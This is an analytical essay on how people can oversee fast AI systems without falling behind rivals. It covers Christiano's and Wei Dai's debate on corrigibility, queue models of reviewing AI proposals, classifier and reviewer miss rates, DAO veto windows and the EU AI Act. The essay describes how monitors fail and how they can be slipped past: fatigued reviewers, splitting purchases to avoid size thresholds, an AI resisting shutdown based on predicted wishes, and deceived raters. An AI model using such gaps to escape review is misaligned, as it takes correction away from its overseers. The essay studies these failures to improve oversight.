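OpenAI and Anthropic could pause for weeks in 2026 without falling far behind, but a group that waits for approval before every action falls further behind each time. Christiano proposes that people approve a goal instead of each action. They would tell their AI to gain flexible influence, keep them in control of that influence, and ask them later how to use it. The AI could then compete at full speed while they decide.

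The Reviewing group would spend its week discussing that instruction instead of the first power station. After that, its AI could buy as quickly as its rival's. But the group would then count as a Delegating group for any single purchase, so its oversight would depend on what the instruction achieves.

### The argument in steps

Christiano's replies to Wei Dai in 2019, together with his later writing on deliberation and competition, amount to an argument with five premises:

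1. People can gain influence before they know what they want to use it for.
2. An aligned AI can find ways to gain influence that are as good as those a rival AI finds.
3. The AI can tell which actions would leave its owners in control, without asking about each one.
4. The AI can keep its owners safe and stop the competition from changing what they want.
5. The decisions that people must make for themselves can wait until they are ready.

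If all five are true, people can deliberate for as long as they like without losing their share of influence.

Christiano prefers this to an AI that estimates its owners' values and then does whatever is best by those values. He thinks such an AI would never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model of them. An AI that gets into a good position and then asks can be wrong about its owners' ultimate values without doing much harm, because they haven't yet used what it gained.

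The last two premises come from his proposal to decouple deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who have to compete but would like to think slowly about what they want. They could agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Or they could compete first and deliberate afterwards, but without AI this works only up to a point, because years of competition would change them both.

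With aligned AI, people could leave the competition to machines. Their own work would soon add so little that they could stop competing, and once they knew what they wanted, they could direct their AIs to use the resulting influence to pursue it. Christiano hopes that people could then change slowly, in ways that feel familiar, while technology changes quickly around them. He guesses that if everyone waited, each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the future's value.

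In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano explained why people can't simply opt out of the competition. If all property were secure, a cautious person could stay on her own land and take things slowly. But most resources are unclaimed, and whoever has faster technology will get more of them. An AI that collected her share would give her some of the freedom that secure property would. He guessed that the danger from AI might still be a third as large without competition, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical.

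### Wei Dai's chess game

Wei Dai asked what would happen if the AI's owner failed to realise that some resource was valuable, since resources include strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop, as well as money. Christiano replied that the owner only had to understand the general argument. If she expects the resources her rivals are gathering to be more useful than her AI's, then by her own judgment her AI should do what the others are doing.

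Wei Dai responded by imagining himself playing chess against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is getting into better positions, but that doesn't tell him how to do the same. His only option is to turn every decision over to an AI of his own, which aims directly at winning and ignores his preferences about how to win.

Keeping a veto wouldn't help him much. Suppose his AI proposes giving up the queen to force checkmate twelve moves later. He can't see the checkmate, so he refuses, and he loses the game. Stopping the clock while he thought would help only if he could use the time to understand the move, so this handicap is separate from review delay. The Reviewing group would be in the same position if its AI proposed buying a loss-making factory for reasons nobody could follow.

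Wei Dai concluded from examples like this that there is "a fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals would avoid. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that understands the goals correctly and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially when unaligned AIs are ready to exploit human errors.

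Christiano answered that he had in mind a broader instruction than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable", something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". On this reading, he can accept most of the chess example. The owner's goal is "acquire flexible influence" instead of "win the game", and the owner does leave the moves to the AI.

Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. In earlier posts about safety, Christiano had described AIs that learn narrow preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without causing new ones. An AI like that is easy to supervise, but it would not win a contest for the world's resources. When Christiano discussed competitiveness, he used the term broadly enough to cover almost any strategy. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were only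 steps in training. The AI people finally used would have learned from an even smarter AI, whose judgments about resources would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about them.

A chess player knows when he has won, but the owner of a superhuman AI also wants to stay in control, and she may be unable to tell whether she is. Suppose the Reviewing group's AI pays for forty power stations with a loan that lets the lender take them over if electricity prices fall. If nobody in the group understands the terms, they will all think they are in control until prices fall.

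### Preferences on reflection

Christiano's solution is for the AI to follow people's preferences on reflection, meaning what they would want if they had thought the matter through, rather than the preferences they state when asked. The group has said nothing against the loan, but it would object if it understood the terms, so an AI that followed the group's preferences on reflection would look for another lender. Christiano argues that the instruction to "remain in control" makes sense only on this reading, because people often can't tell whether they are in control.

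Other commenters found this confusing. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, asked whether an AI that served people's short-term preferences on reflection would feed them sweets, since on reflection they like the taste and avoid sweets only for long-term reasons. Christiano said it would not, because he meant preferences about what happens in the near future, and people rank those outcomes partly by their later effects.

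Riceissa raised a harder problem, which is that reflection is meant to change people's minds. A person who had reflected would disagree with her present self about many things, so an AI that obeyed the reflective version would often make the present one unhappy. Christiano thought this shouldn't happen with an AI that understood people well and was realistic about its own uncertainty. If such an AI decided not to be corrigible, he wrote, "we should expect it to be right on average".

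Wei Dai then compared this with an older definition of corrigibility from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. By that definition, a corrigible AI must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. Suppose a member of the Reviewing group tries to turn the AI off, and it predicts that on reflection she would want it to keep running. The institute's definition requires the AI to let her turn it off, but an AI that acts on her predicted reflection may stop her, even though its prediction could be wrong.

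Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He added that it might still be wise to make AIs corrigible in every case, for robustness. This concession is important because it leaves the final decision to a real person, however confident the AI is about what she would decide after long thought.

Wei Dai also pointed out that the AI must learn more than a wish to be corrected. It must learn how its owner would want to reflect and apply this to the right person, starting from an accurate picture of her mind. If it gets the reflection wrong, it may conclude that she wouldn't want to be able to correct it. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and said the plan's most likely failure was an AI that wasn't.

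### Whether predicted approval is oversight

An AI that acts when it predicts its owner would approve, as Christiano's seems to, causes no review delay. Whether its owner is still overseeing it depends on the purpose of oversight. If the purpose is only to get the actions she would have approved, a perfect prediction works as well as asking her, and is faster. But people also review an AI's proposals in case it has misunderstood what they want, and the prediction doesn't catch this because it relies on the same misunderstanding. An AI that wrongly thinks its owner would love to own a building full of asbestos will also predict that she would approve the purchase.

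The group could test the AI's predictions without delaying purchases. The AI could buy at once and record its prediction, and the group could later judge a random sample of the purchases. If 3 of 200 predictions were wrong, the group could estimate that the AI misjudges its members' wishes about 1.5% of the time. It could then decide which purchases still needed an actual answer from its members.

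This test works for ordinary preferences but is much weaker for the preferences people would have after reflection. When the group disagrees with a prediction, the AI may have misread the group, or the group may not have thought long enough. An AI that wanted to avoid correction could always give the second explanation, and an honest AI might give it too. To find out which was true, people would have to do the reflecting, which takes the time the prediction was supposed to save.

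Predicted approval is therefore better described as a way for an AI to obey people than as a form of human oversight. It can be part of a system that people oversee, provided they check some of the predictions and can stop the AI without first having to persuade it about what they really want. An off-switch protects the group only if someone notices that something has gone wrong, and nobody did in the loan example.

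### Signing off on plans nobody understands

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes the choice people face when they do look at an AI's plans. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". People could face this choice well before AI is better than them at everything, since it may be far ahead of them in one subject.

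The reviewing group would face the same choice with a plan it couldn't follow, and a longer review would not necessarily help. A group that approves only the goal has in effect approved all such plans in advance. That is reasonable if the AI is trying to do what the group wants. But people have to establish this during training, which is what Christiano was describing when he raised the dilemma. One could train an AI to run a company by rewarding it for profits, whatever methods it used. Christiano thinks this is dangerous and would rather reward decisions because people understand why they are good. So people can stop judging the means in everyday use only if someone judged them well enough in training.

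He proposes debate as a solution. One AI makes a proposal, another attacks it, the first replies, and a person decides who has won. In a good debate, telling the truth would be the best way to win. The person doesn't need to examine every consideration, because the critic can choose any line of attack, and its failure suggests that none would have worked.

Christiano was unsure whether debates work like this. He asked his listeners to imagine a clever person who knows no calculus judging an argument between two quantum physicists about an experiment. The judge can't learn the physics during the debate but still has to reach the right verdict. Random mistakes would do little harm in training, even if the judge made them 40% of the time, because they average out. But if the judge consistently favored answers that are easy to defend, the AI would learn to give those answers.

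He also proposed letting the human judge use copies of the AI as assistants. Each new version would be slightly smarter than its assistants, which would divide up the work of checking it. By the end of training a superintelligence this way, "the human's role becomes kind of minimal". People would then rely on a long chain of machines, each checking the next, to preserve what they had wanted at the start. If that worked, they would avoid both sides of the dilemma, though they still wouldn't understand the particle accelerator.

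### Choices that cannot wait

An AI can put off deciding how to use money, but some decisions use up or give away influence immediately. It might sign a permanent treaty, or demolish something that people would later have valued. Someone else may also claim an unowned resource first, as in a race to settle space. In such cases, the AI has to either predict what its owners would want or ask them and wait.

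If the AI asks for human approval before making irreversible choices, the review delay returns for those choices. Approving the goal once helps a great deal if irreversible choices are rare or the AI can foresee them. It helps much less if most of the choices that shape the future are irreversible and hard to foresee.

When a commenter asked about space, Christiano agreed that deliberation by biological humans would be slow. He had imagined people having ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but now thought this might not be realistic. His best single guess, which he considered unlikely in absolute terms, was that some people would take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. Before that, others would quickly reach agreements that kept the slow ones from taking "a huge competitive hit".

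An AI's decision to build its own successor is also hard to reverse. The Reviewing group's AI needs time to check that each new version still serves the group. A rival that cares little about what goals its successors pursue can skip these checks and try new designs more freely. Similarly, some countries founded colonies that later broke away but still spread much of the parent country's culture. That result is acceptable to a parent that cares only about being influential, but it is a failure for a group that wants to decide later how to use its influence, because someone else now controls that influence.

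### Bargains made before anyone has won

Christiano points out that waiting can also spoil negotiations. Suppose Alice and Bob start discussing how to share the future before they know whose AI will do better. If they talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs advance quickly, Alice or Bob may become far more powerful than the other before they agree. Both would have liked to promise early on to treat each other with respect, but the more powerful one would no longer have much reason to make that promise.

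Suppose Alice and her rival each have an even chance of winning, and the winner will get 90% of all resources and the loser 10%. Each values a share at its square root, so extra resources matter less to someone who already has plenty. Without an agreement, each can expect a value of (√0.9 + √0.1)/2, or about 0.63. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both would accept it beforehand. Once Alice has won, her 90% is worth about 0.95 to her, so an equal split would leave her worse off.

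Agreeing in a hurry would avoid this, but it might lead them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted. Christiano suggests that they could quickly agree on something smaller, perhaps not to find out who is winning until they have settled the rest. Or they could agree to divide resources long after the competition, according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who would win. His strangest suggestion is that Alice, having won, could simulate a world in which Bob had won. If she did it carefully enough, she couldn't rule out being in a simulation herself, run by Bob to find out how generous she would be.

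He calls these ideas "pretty weird" and says he has no real account of how to cope with the problem. The smallest agreement seems the most practical, because people can promise to treat one another decently without first settling what they ultimately value. But they have to make the promise early, and their AIs must be able to enforce it on whoever wins.

### Persuasion

Christiano worries more about persuasion. Alice and Bob have to talk to deliberate well, since each knows things the other doesn't and neither can resolve a disagreement alone. But each also has a reason to mislead the other or play on the other's fears. The smarter of the two will be better at this, so both have a reason to become smarter quickly, even if they would rather take it slowly. They are then competing with each other in their own conversation, even though they had handed the competition to their AIs.

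Rivals could deliberate separately for a long time, but they would stop learning from each other, and either might decide to treat the other as an enemy by the time they met again. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, if they could define manipulation and detect it. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to separate deliberation from competition completely. Intent alignment doesn't solve the problem, because an obedient AI will carry out its user's wishes even if someone else has manipulated the user into having them.

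Approving only the goal may even make manipulation more rewarding. Someone who tricks the Reviewing group about a single power station gains at most that power station. But if the group's AI has been gathering influence for thirty years and is waiting for one decision about how to use it, whoever can change that decision gains all of that influence. The group could reduce this risk by deciding how to use a small part of its resources at a time, with long gaps between decisions so that people could change their minds.

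### Deliberation without competition

Competition also punishes some bad thinking, and people would lose that discipline if their AIs protected them completely from competition. Christiano gives three examples. Alice never gets round to caring what happens to her resources. Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions. Charlie is careless and will sooner or later build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. All three would normally lose influence to people who did better, but in a fully decoupled world they would keep their share. Christiano finds this scary but still favours decoupling on balance.

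Wei Dai fears that almost everyone might turn out like Bob's community. He thinks today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match richer countries. Perhaps nobody knows how to deliberate well without such pressure. Beliefs also serve partly as signals, so ways of thinking may drift at random, as fashions do. In the past, competition selected the groups that had happened on effective ways of thinking, but without competition nothing obvious would stop the drift.

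He also asked what would happen to discussion. He argued that much of what people say and think is meant to make them look clever, loyal or rich, which helps them win allies, jobs and partners. If AI assistants competed for these on people's behalf, that motive might disappear, and nobody knows how well people would argue without it.

Wei Dai thought that bad deliberation would probably destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easier failures but would not prevent most of the harder ones. On his figures, giving up that discipline would lose about 5% of the future's value, a modest loss in exchange for the freedom to think slowly. On Wei Dai's, the loss could be much larger, depending on how many of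 the failures competition would have prevented.

Neither Christiano nor Wei Dai has much evidence for his figure, since no society has ever deliberated for generations while machines took care of its survival. Christiano sees little sign in history of societies going permanently backwards, and he notes that violence and insecure property, which a decoupled world is supposed to prevent, were essential to many of the bad cases. Wei Dai admits he has no direct evidence of permanent decline either, though he sees severe decline in current public debate.

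Christiano thinks the easier failures are dangerous mainly because someone might lock in a bad view before having time to abandon it. He would therefore consider limiting some kinds of binding commitment that AI makes possible. He also suggests keeping competition in harmless forms, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. A careful group could impose some of the discipline on itself by looking for choices that would make it lose in open competition and asking whether it still wanted to make them.

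### Rivals who never stop to think

The argument so far depends on the assumption that reflection can take place away from the competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He accepts that human labour will almost certainly become uncompetitive, and that human values might survive this if capable AIs worked to promote them. But he thinks some values may be at a disadvantage even when everyone's AI is perfectly aligned. One of several possible causes he suggests is that less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage "even if they're making mistakes by their own lights".

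His example is a strategy that works well but causes a lot of suffering. Some agents would reject it if they thought about it, but they never do, so they use it. A more reflective competitor considers the suffering and rejects the strategy. It loses influence because it gave up an effective strategy, and this would be true even if it had decided in a second.

Competition doesn't correct this kind of mistake. Charlie eventually loses resources through carelessness, and a group that reviews its decisions may overtake him by avoiding those losses. But the unreflective agent in Carlsmith's example gains resources while losing something it would have cared about if it had stopped to think. The break-even rule for review counts only resources, so the agent's mistake would count as a success under that rule.

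The advantage might disappear if the Delegating group's AI also acted on what its owners would want after careful thought. It would then reject the same strategy, whether or not they ever thought about it. The advantage exists only if the AI follows what its owners say they want or what they happen to want now. An owner who wanted to win might well choose such an AI, and a developer competing for customers might sell one. Careful groups would then need their rivals' AIs, as well as their own, to act on what their owners would want on reflection.

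Carlsmith offers this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be. He worries more about agents he compares to locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Nobody can persuade a locust that it is making a mistake, because it is getting what it wants. An unreflective rival might change its mind if someone showed it the suffering, but it would have to stop and listen. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least against the locusts, although the amount of control this might take frightens him.

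## Ways to shorten review or slow every competitor

A careful group has many options between approving every action and approving only the goal. It can review fewer proposals, review them sooner, or let some go ahead while people are still reviewing them. If it still falls behind, it can try to make its rivals wait too.

### Reviewing by stakes

The easiest way to shorten review is to stop reviewing things that hardly matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact, or that the AI is unsure about. Small proposals then avoid the delay entirely, and large ones spend less time in the queue, though people still need as long to understand them and agree.

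Choosing cases for human review by their stakes can select different cases than choosing them by the AI's uncertainty. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system in which layers of AI agents check one another and pass some cases to clinicians. The agents were often more than 90% confident about the cases they passed on, but passed them on because the risk to the patient was high. A rule based on confidence alone would have kept many of those cases from the clinicians.

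Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* proposes the same division on a larger scale, with agents doing routine work and people making strategic decisions. It reports that AI safety advocates call this unrealistic because autonomous AI keeps getting faster and cheaper. Whether the division is practical depends largely on how often strategic decisions come up. A group that buys one company a year has time to consider the purchase, but it probably wouldn't if its AI proposed a takeover every day.

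Grading review by the size of the decision also gives the AI a way around its reviewers. If people approve only purchases of two or more power stations, the AI can buy forty without approval by buying them one at a time. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because separate purchases may be the quickest way to get the job done.

### A thousand proposals a day

Suppose the reviewing group's AI makes 1,000 proposals a day and people can study 20. Ten of the proposals would do serious damage, and a person who studies one of those ten notices the problem four times out of five.

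The group also needs an AI to do the grading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, and these can stand in for the grader's. A fast filter missed 6.6% of dangerous commands and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. When a slower check took a second look at whatever the filter had flagged, the two together missed 17% but flagged only 0.4% of harmless commands. (The miss rates come from just 52 real cases, and business proposals may be harder to grade than commands.)

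*Flow-by-Flow* gives a rule for the backlog:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *Q*ₜ + *A*ₜ − *K*)

Here *Q* is the backlog, *A* is the number of proposals that arrive for review each day, and *K* is the number people can review each day (20 in this example).

| Rule | Sent to people each day | Backlog after 20 working days | Serious errors that go ahead each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything in order | 1,000 | 19,600 | 0.04 |
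| People review 20 at random, and the rest go ahead | 20 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Grader misses 17%, flags 0.4% of harmless proposals | 12 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Grader misses 6.6%, flags 8.5%, and flagged proposals wait | 93 | 1,470 | 1.1 |
| The same, but flagged proposals that nobody reads go ahead | 93 | 0 | 8.4 |

A group that reviews everything makes almost no serious errors because it carries out almost no proposals. After twenty working days, a new proposal would wait nearly four years for review. With the 17% grader, 988 proposals go ahead at once and people read the other twelve the same day. The grader fails to flag about half of the 3.4 serious errors, and people read the others but miss the problem.

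The grader that misses fewer dangers does worse if the group won't wait for its reviewers. It sends them 93 proposals a day, so they have time to read only about a fifth of the dangerous ones it has found. The group could instead reject every flagged proposal that nobody has time to read. That would let through only about one serious error a day, but it would also block about 66 good proposals, probably including some of the group's best.

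These results depend on people paying attention. Anthropic tested this by replacing one of Claude Code's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid software testers refused it. If the Reviewing group's people were that inattentive, 8.9 serious errors a day would go ahead under the 17% grader, only slightly fewer than if they carefully read 20 proposals picked at random.

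Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how such fatigue affects safety. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until it is only 20% reliable. When this reviewer saw every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it saw only the riskiest 72% of actions. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among dozens of dull ones. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and tested it on only 125 actions, so the exact numbers mean little. The testers' results suggest that the direction is right, although they refused few dangerous commands even when fresh.

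A bad grader would be hard to notice because the review queue would be short and look healthy. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test of Anthropic's classifier on 128 ambiguous cases found that it missed 81% of the dangerous ones. In the example, a grader that bad would let 8.5 serious errors a day go ahead while sending people only about six proposals.

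Spot checks would also be slow to reveal the problem. With the 17% grader, people have time to review about eight more proposals a day. If they picked these at random from the proposals the grader had passed, they would find a serious error about once every 94 working days. Planting known errors among the proposals would measure the grader's accuracy much sooner.

### Permission in advance

Prior authorisation removes all of the delay for the actions it covers. Busy people like it, and Claude Code's users often grant it too broadly. Anthropic found that by June 2026 many had written rules that let the agent run any program in a common programming language, which in practice lets it do nearly anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass its classifier.

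People can also authorise too much without writing a rule. In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (abandoned lines of work on a piece of software). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

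The Reviewing group's price limit for power stations has a similar weakness. If prices fall because the government is about to ban that kind of station, the AI will buy stations the group no longer wants. A cap on the number of purchases and an expiry date would limit the damage, but the group would have to do a new review each time the permission expired.

### Letting proposals pass unless someone objects

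A veto window limits how long a decision can wait for review. The best working examples are in blockchain organisations, usually called DAOs. Their members vote with tradable tokens, and in many DAOs software carries out whatever the members approve. A time lock makes the software wait before it acts.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 of the richest DAOs. In 24, the vote takes place on the blockchain and the software can carry out the result without a trusted official. Nine of those have no delay after a vote, and the others wait one to three days. Uniswap, a large currency exchange run this way, waits two days. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) explains that the delay gives members time to re-examine a decision and, if it turns out to be malicious, approve a replacement.

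Lido lets people earn interest on the cryptocurrency ether. Its *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track* describes a system in which minor proposals pass without approval after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of the tokens object. Lido's *Easy Track guide* adds that members can still object after that, until someone puts the proposal into effect.

For other decisions, Lido uses a waiting period that gets longer when people object. A proposal normally waits three days. If depositors holding 1% of the ether in Lido's system signal opposition, decisions stop for 5 to 45 days. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calling the scheme imperfect but useful against "particularly harmful actions". A group that copied the scheme would have long waits only for contested proposals, but a rival that acquired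 enough votes to object could deliberately keep the group waiting.

Attackers have tested these protections. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an April 2022 attack on a DAO called Beanstalk, whose emergency function let a proposal with two-thirds of the votes take effect at once. The attacker got that share by borrowing about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction, and did about $182 million of damage. Many DAOs avoid this danger by starting each vote some time after the proposal, when such a loan would already have ended.

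Pahari and colleagues also looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired enough votes to push through a harmful proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the five that succeeded, someone had veto power but didn't use it, so a review window protects a group only if someone is watching for harmful proposals.

People also get tired of watching. In July 2024, attackers made three similar proposals to a DAO called Compound, and the number of members voting against them fell each time. On the third, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the final 34 minutes, too late for most opponents to respond. The proposal passed, and Compound later gave someone veto power. Members of the Reviewing group might similarly stop reading purchases after letting 300 sensible ones through.

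None of these organisations shows whether a group with a veto window can keep up with a rival that has none. If the machines need 27 days for each round of investment, adding a three-day window to every round reduces the group's growth rate to 90% of its rival's.

### Help from other AIs

AI can shorten the reading by explaining a proposal to reviewers, or it can do the reviewing itself. Most available measurements are of the second use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when a classifier checks its commands than under the previous default.

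The same classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Making every command also wait for a person's approval would therefore have raised the number blocked to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point.

People may review better when more is at stake. The testers weren't working on their own software, and it's easy to approve a small request quickly in the middle of another task. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

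In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a piece of work as permission to delete part of the record. Users can judge what they agreed to better than any classifier can, so asking them a short question may be more useful than a long human review of the code.

AI explanations carry a subtler risk, because a reviewer who reads only a summary relies on the AI that wrote it. Little is known about how well people oversee agents with this kind of help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that can work alone for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether it still applies.

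### More reviewers and smaller steps

Adding reviewers can shorten only the queue, and clearing it may take many of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that AI agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week. If each took half an hour to review, Stripe would need about sixteen full-time reviewers, which it can afford. In the earlier example, the Reviewing group would need fifty times as many reviewers as it has, and that number would double each time its AI's output doubled.

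More reviewers also means more disagreement. Turan had an AI play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people may disagree less, but if reviewers work separately, whether a proposal is approved depends partly on who reviews it. A second opinion would reduce that luck but bring back some of the delay.

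Reversible trial steps let a group act before people finish their review. The Reviewing group might pay a power station's owner a small fee to reserve the station for a week. The group would still lose a week's income, but nobody else could buy the station while people decided. Or the AI could buy one station immediately and ask about the other thirty-nine while people watched how the first performed.

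This works only if the first step is reversible. Claude Code lets its agent edit files within a project without a check, because Anthropic reasons that programmers can see and undo such edits. Machine Heart reports that many risky changes got past the classifier this way. A programmer can restore an edited settings file in seconds, but if a running system has already read the new settings and deleted a customer's data, restoring the file won't bring the data back.

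### Supervising the supervisor

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, argue that people will eventually have to hand over much of the supervision to AI as well. They expect that once AIs make better strategic decisions than people, an AI that doesn't have to consult anyone will have a speed advantage over closely supervised competitors. As an alternative to fully autonomous AIs, they propose "aligned delegates", which act on their own within an assigned task and have no lasting goals outside it.

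A delegate follows explicit instructions even when it thinks it knows better, unlike an AI that serves the preferences its user would have on reflection. Tallinn and Ngo would even penalise an AI for doing something useful that nobody had asked for. This slows the work somewhat, but it makes the boundaries of the task easier to teach and check.

One proposal is for users to keep rating a small part of what their AIs do, and for developers to train later versions on the ratings. The ratings cause no delay because the AI has already acted. But people will find it harder to judge an AI's work as the AI improves, and it may make decisions too fast for anyone to follow. It may also learn to deceive the people rating it. In one experiment, a person rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the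 ball.

At that point, Tallinn and Ngo think only other AIs could provide enough good supervision. One option is a reward model, which learns to rate behaviour as people do and can then do so billions of times. Another is for AIs to supervise each other, for example through debates like those Christiano proposed. Both still need people. Debates need a person to judge them, and reward models need new ratings. When people stopped supplying those ratings in one set of experiments, the AIs eventually found bad behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

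If people can't tell whether an AI serves them, they may not be able to tell whether an AI supervising it does either. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* raises this worry about using AI to govern AI, and adds that people may not accept the result as legitimate. It draws on administrative law for guidance, because legislatures also have to control agencies that know more than they do.

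Moving the problem to a supervising AI can still help, because people can test the supervisor without holding up the AI it supervises. The Reviewing group could spend a month testing its supervisor with fraudulent purchase plans while the supervisor kept approving or refusing real ones within seconds. Its people would then review one fairly stable system instead of a thousand proposals a day.

The supervisor must also make different mistakes from the AI it checks. If the first AI makes a serious error in one proposal out of a hundred and the supervisor independently catches 90% of them, a serious error gets through in one proposal out of a thousand. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the supervisor may catch almost none. As one protection against this, Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations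 can't sway its decision.

This protection doesn't help if both AIs misunderstand the group in the same way, because neither will ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving some decisions to people anyway, so that people stay in practice and the AIs get new examples to learn from. The group could choose decisions with distant deadlines, so that this causes little delay.

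### Agreements among rivals

If these measures still leave the Reviewing group behind, it could ask its rivals to wait too, which would keep everyone's share of influence the same. Stock exchanges can impose such a delay because every order passes through their machines, and a DAO's software delays every member's proposal. But two rival companies or countries have no shared system that could impose a delay on both.

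Suppose two equal groups agree to spend one week in every four on review, and one of them secretly stops. It then grows a third faster than the other. Six months of cheating raises its share of their combined total from 50% to 52% if a group without review doubles every year, and to 74% if it doubles every month. Either group would gain by cheating, so the agreement needs inspectors who can detect cheating well within one doubling time.

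Inspectors would find it hard to tell whether reviewers had thought about a proposal, so the easiest way to cheat is to keep the reviewers but have them stop reading. A minimum waiting period is easier to check, because a trusted computer can record when a proposal arrived and block its release until the period ends. That would equalise the delay, though not the quality of the deliberation. Inspectors could also see whether a factory existed, but a decision to copy an AI onto more computers might leave no visible trace.

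Tallinn and Ngo think coordinating to slow research would take a lot of trust or strong enforcement. They suggest legal commitments that would make companies more trustworthy, such as a windfall clause, which is a company's advance promise to share extraordinary profits. Such a clause lowers the reward for winning, and therefore for cheating, at least if the winner wants money. But a group that wants influence could spend its earnings on expansion before it had any profits to share.

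They are more hopeful about sharing information. Only a tiny fraction of the data that self-driving cars collect concerns crashes and moments when a person had to take over, so car companies could share that fraction without giving away much of their advantage. AI developers could likewise share the errors their reviewers caught, which would help each developer decide what it could safely authorise in advance. But a company that withheld its own errors would still benefit from everyone else's, and it might be hard to catch.

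Tallinn and Ngo expect cooperation on alignment because a misaligned AI could harm everyone. The two groups here have less reason to cooperate, since each group's AI already obeys its owners. The Delegating group would give up a real advantage and in return get only some protection from the other group's accidents.

### Article 14 and the right to interrupt

Laws can remove the need for companies to trust each other by making them all follow the same rule. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it.

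The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement does less to equalise review delay than many people assume, because it generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each action. A veto or a stop button may be enough. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers may exempt the police and border authorities.

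The law treats an AI as high-risk if it keeps an electricity supply safe, but not if it only decides to buy a power station. The Delegating group could therefore continue buying at full speed, at least until it began running what it had bought. The law also exempts military systems and most research before a product reaches the market, and speed may matter a great deal in both areas.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, a company that prepares early has to compete with others that don't.

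Once the duties apply, a company can gain by appointing an overseer without giving them enough time to do the job. Regulators can easily check that a stop button exists, but they will struggle to tell whether anybody would press it. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A group with €1 billion that doubles every year gains about €13 million by skipping one week of review, so a €15 million fine would only slightly exceed that gain.

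### Audits and liability

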